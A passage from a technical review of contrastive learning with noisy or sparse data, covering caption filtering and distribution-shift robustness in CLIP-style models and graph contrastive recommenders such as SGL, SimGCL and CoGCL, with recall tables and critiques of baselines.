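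These results are strong evidence for choosing data carefully, but they do not measure the effect of wrong captions alone. Some of the filters that Gadre and colleagues tried use caption keywords or image embeddings to select pairs by subject, so they can raise ImageNet scores even if every discarded caption was accurate. Another filter sets a threshold on CLIP's own similarity score, so it cannot detect wrong captions that CLIP has learned to score as good matches.

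*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) found that filtering by this kind of similarity score helps only up to a point. Filtering first removed captions that plainly did not fit, but most of the remaining pairs were plausible, and the score then depended more on incidental properties such as caption length or writing in the picture. The paper's method therefore keeps the top 70 per cent of pairs, then replaces one phrase in the caption at a time and checks whether the similarity changes. If replacing the object, its attribute or a relation makes no difference, the similarity comes from something else.

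*Trust the Model* (2025) uses a small vision-language model to judge each pair. It reports better captions after filtering but warns that filtering too much may reduce diversity. The study evaluated generated captions, not a contrastive model. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* looks for bad pairs by estimating how each training pair affects the model. The standard tools for this are suited to losses that treat each example separately, so they need changes for a contrastive loss, where every item is also a negative for others.

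Discarding sound data can also help, so a gain from pruning does not prove that the discarded examples were noisy. *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* reports that removing examples near the boundary between classes improved later classification. Supervised learning relies on such examples, but without labels, an ambiguous picture may resemble pictures of another class so closely that it disrupts how the model groups images.

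Filtering hurt in the experiments with small datasets, where data was scarce, and helped in those with DataComp, where computing time was scarce. Fang and colleagues had half a million pairs and lost accuracy by filtering them. Gadre and colleagues had 12.8 billion pairs and a fixed amount of computing time, and filtering improved accuracy a great deal. Noisy pairs are worth keeping when there are no others to use, but they are a poor use of computing time when cleaner ones are available.

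### Robustness to unfamiliar images

CLIP and ALIGN are also well known for robustness to distribution shift, which is different from robustness to noise in the training data. They lose less accuracy than earlier models when the test pictures differ from those in standard benchmarks, for example when they are sketches or show objects from odd angles. Models trained on ImageNet typically lose 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs collected by the same method as the original, while CLIP loses 6.

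Fang and colleagues set out to find the cause. They used a measure called effective robustness, which removes the advantage that a more accurate model has on every test:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score on the shifted test. If such a model scores 75 per cent on ImageNet and 63 on ImageNetV2, a CLIP model that scores 75 and 69 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

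The study considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out size, since training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test language and the loss together, Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on ImageNet photographs with their Flickr text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. Neither was more robust than the other, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Varying the prompts in more than a hundred ways did no better than mixing random guesses into the predictions.

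They then switched to photographs from YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions that covers a wider range of subjects than ImageNet. They pretrained a network on the photographs without the text, using SimCLR, then trained it as a classifier on the 11 per cent of photographs whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average on shifted tests (%) |
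|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the text | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The second model uses no language encoder, yet its effective robustness is similar to CLIP's. This experiment doesn't rule out the contrastive loss as the cause, because SimCLR uses one too. The evidence against the loss comes from the experiment with the shared ImageNet photographs and from a further test, in which several self-supervised methods pretrained on ImageNet, including a version of SimCLR, showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the training pictures accounts for nearly all of the gain.

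*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a contrastive loss can contribute to robustness in two ways. First, an ordinary classifier only has to separate cows from camels, so it can rely on the grass behind the cows, but a contrastive loss also pushes two different cows apart, which favours features that vary from cow to cow. Second, when captions mention details, what the model learns about a detail in one class helps it with other classes. The theory predicts that richer captions bring more robustness.

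The theory and the experiments may both be right. The proof shows what the loss can do when captions are informative, but Flickr titles and tags may seldom describe the details the result depends on. The two papers also measure different things. Higher accuracy on shifted pictures counts as effective robustness only if it is higher than the ImageNet score would predict. So the earlier finding that adding a contrastive loss to cross-entropy improved accuracy on unusual photographs and drawings does not by itself show effective robustness.

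Noisy captions contribute indirectly to CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues point out that training on free text removes the need for consistent class labels, which makes it much easier to assemble a large and varied collection of pictures. A method that tolerates imperfect captions can learn from pictures that nobody would have paid to label.

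## Sparse data: recommender systems

An online shop may have only five purchases from a customer, and some of those may be mistakes. Unlike developers who train on web captions, which also contain many errors, the shop can't collect more data from that customer. Researchers who add contrastive losses to recommender systems claim that the losses help with both the shortage of data and the errors in it.

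### A contrastive loss beside the ranking loss

Most of these systems treat the records as a graph. Every user and every item is a node, and every click or purchase is a link. LightGCN, the usual starting point, learns one vector per node and then mixes it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. In each layer, user $u$ receives

$$e_u^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{e_i^{(l)}}{\sqrt{|N_u||N_i|}}$$

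where $N_u$ is the set of items linked to $u$ and $N_i$ is the set of users linked to item $i$. Items collect from users in the same way. The final embedding averages all the layers, and the predicted score $\hat y_{ui}$ is the dot product of the user's and the item's final embeddings.

This mixing can amplify an error. Suppose a user has five links. A genuine purchase of a bestseller with 400 buyers gets weight $1/\sqrt{2000}$, or about 0.02, while an accidental click on an obscure item with four buyers gets weight $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22, so the click counts ten times as much. In later layers, the obscure item's other buyers and their purchases also affect this user's embedding.

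LightGCN trains with a ranking loss called BPR (Bayesian personalised ranking). For each item $i$ user $u$ clicked, it draws one random item $j$ the user did not click and minimises $-\log \sigma(\hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uj})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A user with five clicks supplies only five comparisons in each pass through the data.

SGL, a recommender that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a second training signal. At the start of each epoch, it makes two altered copies of the graph by deleting a random share $\rho$ of the links from each. A node's embeddings in the two copies form a positive pair, and the negatives are other users if the node is a user, or other items if it is an item. The total loss is BPR plus $\lambda$ times InfoNCE. Because the two copies contain different subsets of a user's clicks, an encoder trained to match a node's embeddings across them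 should learn not to depend on any single click.

At a deletion rate of 10 per cent, both copies contain a given click in 81 per cent of epochs, and exactly one copy contains it in 18 per cent. Matching the two views discourages dependence on the click only in those 18 per cent. The procedure also treats accidental and genuine clicks alike, so any advantage must come from the genuine ones being consistent with each other.

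### False links and short histories

In the false-link test by Wu and colleagues, both LightGCN and SGL became less accurate as the number of false links increased, but SGL lost less accuracy, and the difference grew with the noise. The test measured accuracy by recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the system's top 20 suggestions. On Amazon-Book, a set of book purchases, SGL trained with 20 per cent extra false links still had higher recall than LightGCN trained on clean data. With clean data, SGL's recall was 4.78 per cent and LightGCN's was 4.10 per cent, so SGL lost at most about 14 per cent of its recall to the false links.

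Jiang, Huang and Xia (2023), in *Adaptive Graph Contrastive Learning for Recommendation*, replaced the random deletion with two trained networks in their model, AdaGCL. One learns to generate graphs that resemble the real one, and the other learns which links to remove. To test robustness to noise, they swapped 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the genuine links for fake ones and measured each model's accuracy relative to its own clean score. AdaGCL's accuracy dropped least in most cases, and SGL's dropped less than LightGCN's. The paper plots these drops but does not tabulate them. The scores on clean data show how the gain varies with the length of users' histories.

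| Dataset | Links per user | LightGCN, recall (%) | SGL | AdaGCL with random deletion | AdaGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate (beer reviews) | 132 | 11.02 | 11.38 | 11.63 | 12.16 |
| Last.FM (music) | 49 | 23.49 | 24.27 | 24.76 | 26.03 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 4 | 7.61 | 8.03 | 8.52 | 8.73 |

AdaGCL improves on LightGCN by 10 per cent on BeerAdvocate and 15 per cent on Yelp. The gains differ only modestly, although the datasets' histories differ thirtyfold in length. On Yelp, a version that deletes links at random achieves about four fifths of AdaGCL's gain, so learning which links to remove helps least on the dataset with the sparsest records.

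Jiang and colleagues also compared final scores for groups of Yelp users and items with different numbers of records. AdaGCL beat LightGCN and SGL in every group, including users with ten interactions or fewer. All three models suffered more from a lack of records about an item than about a user. Wu and colleagues found that false links did more damage on Amazon-Book than on Yelp2018, another collection of Yelp reviews, and attributed the difference to sparsity. The greater harm from sparse item records may explain this result, because Amazon-Book has more links per user than Yelp2018 (57 against 49) but fewer per item (33 against 41).

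Both benchmarks keep only users and items with at least ten interactions, so they exclude customers with five purchases. Alibaba-iFashion, a dataset of clothing clicks with about five interactions per user, is closer to the case the argument is about.

### Gains without altering the graph

If SGL worked by making the model less dependent on single clicks, its results should depend on how it deletes links. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) noted in *Are Graph Augmentations Necessary?* that several studies had found gains even after deleting 90 per cent of the links. At that rate, a user with five links has a $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, chance of losing them all in a given copy. LightGCN then returns the user's starting vector, with no information from neighbours. In 35 per cent of epochs this happens in both copies, so the user's two views are identical and the contrastive loss can only push the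 user away from other users.

Yu and colleagues tested the extreme case by removing the deletion altogether. The positive pair then always has similarity 1, and the loss for node $i$ becomes

$$-\frac{1}{\tau} + \log\left(e^{1/\tau} + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the node's embedding rescaled to length 1. The first term is a constant, so training can lower the loss only by spreading the embeddings apart. This leaves uniformity without any alignment.

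They also proposed SimGCL, which leaves the graph unchanged and makes its two views by shifting the embeddings. At each layer it adds a random vector of small fixed length whose coordinates have the same signs as the embedding's, so the shift turns the embedding by a small angle. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *XSimGCL*, simplified this by using one set of shifted embeddings for both ranking and contrast, and by contrasting the final layer with an earlier one. The table gives recall in per cent for models with three layers. The Amazon-Book figures come from the 2021 paper and the rest from the 2022 one.

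| Method | Yelp2018 | Amazon-Book | Amazon-Kindle | Alibaba-iFashion | Amazon-Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 6.39 | 4.10 | 20.57 | 9.55 | 5.44 |
| SGL, deleting nodes | 6.44 | 4.40 | 20.69 | 10.32 | 6.81 |
| SGL, deleting links | 6.75 | 4.78 | 20.90 | 10.93 | 7.04 |
| SGL, deleting nothing | 6.71 | 4.66 | 20.84 | 10.65 | 6.94 |
| SimGCL | 7.21 | 5.15 | 21.04 | 11.51 | 7.15 |
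| XSimGCL | 7.23 | – | 21.47 | 11.96 | 7.50 |

Without any deletion, SGL keeps 80 to 94 per cent of the gain it gets with link deletion. Deleting whole nodes and their links gives worse results than deleting nothing on all five datasets.

The views still matter somewhat. With one layer on Amazon-Book, SGL improved on LightGCN by 4.9 per cent without deleting links and by 17.4 per cent when it deleted them. Without its random shifts, XSimGCL's recall on Amazon-Kindle falls to 20.48 per cent, slightly below LightGCN's, so the contrastive loss alone gives no gain there. The shifts do almost nothing without the contrastive loss. They also have to be random. When Yu and colleagues chose the shifts that raised the contrastive loss most, recall on iFashion collapsed to 1.58 per cent.

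All these ablations compare final scores on uncorrupted data, so they show that deleting links is largely unnecessary for accuracy, but not whether it helps against false links. A model that only spreads its embeddings might lose as much from false links as LightGCN does, or as little as SGL. Yu and colleagues cite one finding by other researchers, that SimGCL is robust to maliciously injected interactions. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) is about a vulnerability of contrastive recommenders and a defence against it.

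### Popular and rare items

Uniformity helps a recommender because its data are concentrated on popular items. Each BPR comparison moves the user's embedding towards the clicked item and away from a random one. A bestseller appears in thousands of histories, so it draws thousands of users in the same direction, and the mixing between neighbours draws them closer still. When Yu and colleagues plotted LightGCN's embeddings, they found them crowded into narrow arcs, with inactive users clustered around popular items. The contrastive loss pushes nodes away from these popular items.

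Wu and colleagues measured the effect by sorting items into ten groups with equal numbers of interactions. The most popular group contained less than 1 per cent of the items but accounted for 40 to 52 per cent of LightGCN's recall. Multiplying this group's share of recall by the total recall of the three-layer model, for both SGL and LightGCN, separates the recall that comes from the most popular items from the recall that comes from the other nine groups.

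| Dataset | Most popular group: LightGCN → SGL (points) | All other items: LightGCN → SGL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp2018 | 2.54 → 2.45 | 3.85 → 4.30 |
| Amazon-Book | 1.64 → 1.39 | 2.46 → 3.39 |
| Alibaba-iFashion | 5.60 → 3.95 | 5.18 → 7.31 |

SGL is worse than LightGCN at recommending the most popular items on all three datasets, by almost 30 per cent on iFashion. All of its gain comes from less popular items. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with SimGCL. Contrastive learning therefore helps where records are scarce, but much of the improvement in overall recall comes from correcting a bias towards popular items that would exist even if every click were genuine.

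Too much spreading removes the pattern of tastes that the system needs. When Yu and colleagues trained on the contrastive loss alone, recall fell to 2.45 per cent on Yelp2018 and 3.14 per cent on Amazon-Book, well below LightGCN's. The best weight for SimGCL's contrastive loss also varied tenfold between datasets, from 0.2 on the book-ratings dataset Douban-Book to 2 on Amazon-Book.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation via Decision Boundary-aware Graph Contrastive Learning*, argue that excessive uniformity can also make a recommender less robust. They consider the smallest change to a user's embedding $z_u$ that would reverse the order of a clicked item $i$ and an unclicked item $j$. If every coordinate may move by at most the same amount, that amount is

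$$\frac{z_u \cdot (z_i - z_j)}{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two items' coordinates. With $z_u = (1, 0.5)$, $z_i = (0.8, 0.4)$ and $z_j = (0.6, 0.2)$, the scores are 1.0 and 0.7 and the margin is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A contrastive loss that pushes users apart without regard to their tastes may shrink such margins, and then a small disturbance can change the ranking. Tang and colleagues add training examples shifted as far as the ranking allows, which widens the margins. Their model improved on SimGCL by about 4 per cent on a set of film ratings and a set of Alibaba clicks. These are final scores on clean data, so they support the method more than the claim that uniformity weakens robustness.

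### Better-chosen positives

SGL and SimGCL may gain little from alignment because their positive pairs carry little information. *Enhancing Graph Contrastive Learning with Reliable and Informative Augmentation for Recommendation* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by blocking the gradient through one half of the contrastive loss at a time. In SGL, SimGCL and a similar model, LightGCL, blocking the pull between positives barely reduced accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Blocking the push between negatives removed most of the gain, and SGL then did worse than LightGCN.

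CoGCL builds positives from other users' behaviour. It assigns each user and item four codes, each identifying one of 256 or 512 cluster centres. The first code identifies the centre closest to the embedding, the second identifies the centre closest to what remains after subtracting the first, and so on. Similar items therefore tend to share codes. To make a view, CoGCL replaces some of a user's items with their codes, or adds the codes as extra neighbours, which gives a user with few links more connections. It also treats two users as a positive pair if they share at least three codes or have clicked the same item.

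| Version of the model | Musical instruments, recall in top 10 (%) | Office products, recall in top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 6.60 | 4.17 |
| SimGCL | 7.17 | 4.94 |
| CoGCL, push between negatives only | 7.26 | 4.90 |
| CoGCL, pull between positives only | 7.03 | 4.65 |
| CoGCL, both | 7.88 | 5.82 |

With only the uniformity term, which pushes negatives apart, CoGCL is about as accurate as SimGCL. Restoring the alignment term, which pulls positives together, adds 0.6 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other. Alignment can therefore add to the gain from uniformity if the positives bring in information that the user's own few clicks do not contain.

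The advantage shrinks for users with long histories. CoGCL's lead over the best competing model in top-20 recall was 8 to 12 per cent on the three datasets with five to nine interactions per user, but 3 per cent on Gowalla, a record of places people visited, which has 34 interactions per user. Within datasets, too, the improvement was large among the users with the fewest interactions.

These are final scores without added noise, and accidental clicks may affect CoGCL's positive pairs more than SGL's. SGL pairs two views of the same user, which always belong together, however many of the user's clicks are accidental. CoGCL can also pair different users who clicked the same item, and they may have nothing else in common. If 1,000 users click an item, they form almost 500,000 such pairs, and an accidental click can pair a user with any of the other 999.

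### How strong the baselines are

The gain also depends on how well the comparison model was trained. Wu and colleagues copied LightGCN's scores on Yelp2018 and Amazon-Book from its original paper. For SGL, they searched 144 combinations of six contrastive weights, four temperatures and six deletion rates. *SGCL* (2025) criticises earlier contrastive recommenders for this "tedious manual tuning" of the weight between the two losses.

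The published scores are not independent. In the 2021 paper by Yu and colleagues, the figures for LightGCN and the three versions of SGL on Yelp2018 and Amazon-Book match those of Wu and colleagues to the last digit. In the 2022 paper, one-layer LightGCN scores 5.90 per cent on Yelp2018 instead of 6.31, while SGL's score is unchanged, so SGL's lead at that depth rises from 1 per cent to 8 per cent.

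Yu and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce SGL's published results on Alibaba-iFashion with its published settings, so they searched for new settings. Three research groups have now measured SGL's lead over LightGCN on this dataset.

| Experiment on Alibaba-iFashion | Layers | LightGCN, recall (%) | SGL, recall (%) | SGL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | 10.78 | 11.26 | 4.5% |
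| Yu and colleagues, 2022 | 3 | 9.55 | 10.93 | 14.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2022 | 2 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 0.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 7.16 | 8.46 | 18.2% |

Zheng and colleagues split the data differently, which affects the absolute scores. But the two rows from Yu and colleagues come from the same experiment, in which SGL's lead over LightGCN almost disappears at LightGCN's best depth. SGL keeps improving with more layers, reaching 11.33 per cent at five, so its lead is about 8 per cent when each model uses its best depth.

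Other models without a contrastive loss can also match contrastive ones. Tang and colleagues tested several models on data from Kuaishou, a video platform. GCCF, a graph model without a contrastive loss, had a recall of 13.27 per cent, against 13.25 for SimGCL and 12.82 for SGL, which both use one.

The contrastive loss may not help when the model does not use a graph. Yu and colleagues added their shift-based loss to matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each user and item but does not mix neighbours' vectors. Recall rose from 17.51 to 18.78 per cent on Amazon-Kindle but fell from 5.43 to 5.17 on Yelp2018 and from 9.96 to 9.75 on iFashion. Since iFashion is the sparsest of the three, sparse data alone does not guarantee a gain. The loss improved a plain graph convolutional network on all three datasets, perhaps because contrastive learning counteracts the crowding of vectors that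 mixing causes.

### Replacing the ranking loss

SGL, SimGCL and CoGCL all add a contrastive loss to BPR, which compares each clicked item with one random unclicked item. Part of their gain may come from the contrastive loss's many negatives, which a different ranking loss could provide without a second view of the graph. The sampled softmax loss does this by applying InfoNCE directly to clicks, with the user as the anchor, the clicked item as the positive and a sample of unclicked items as the negatives. With one negative and a temperature of 1, it is the same as BPR.

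DirectAU, another method of this type, trains directly for alignment and uniformity, without altered views. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, its recall was 24.22 per cent on Last.FM, 8.18 on Yelp and 11.82 on BeerAdvocate, compared with 24.27, 8.03 and 11.38 for SGL. A suitable main loss can therefore match SGL without a separate contrastive task, although AdaGCL did better than both.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Learning for Graph Collaborative Filtering*, examined what the softmax loss teaches LightGCN. Because LightGCN only adds and rescales vectors, its score for a user and an item is a sum over pairs of their neighbours:

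$$\hat y_{ui} = \sum_{v}\sum_{v'} S_{uv}\,S_{iv'}\,\left(e_v \cdot e_{v'}\right)$$

Here $v$ runs over every node within a few steps of the user and $v'$ over every node within a few steps of the item. The weights $S$ depend only on the graph, and training adjusts the products $e_v \cdot e_{v'}$. On Amazon-Book, three steps give billions of pairs on average. Most of these neighbours are irrelevant even when every link is genuine.

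To find out how many pairs are useful, Lee and colleagues replaced the learned products with counts of how often two nodes occurred together around observed clicks. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, they obtained the best ranking by keeping only the closest 0.01 per cent of user neighbours and 0.1 per cent of item neighbours, with a ranking score 35 per cent higher than with all neighbours. They found that the softmax loss already gives more weight to pairs whose item-side member resembles the target item, but gives too little weight to whether the other member resembles the user. Their corrected loss, NT-SSM, consistently achieved higher final scores than the plain softmax.

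This selectivity could limit the damage from distant, irrelevant neighbours, but it does not identify false clicks. The sampled softmax treats each click as a positive pair, so an accidental click is a mismatched pair, and the loss pulls hardest on positives with low scores. BPR has the same weakness. SGL keeps BPR as its main loss, so SGL's contrastive term can only compensate for the damage false clicks do through BPR.
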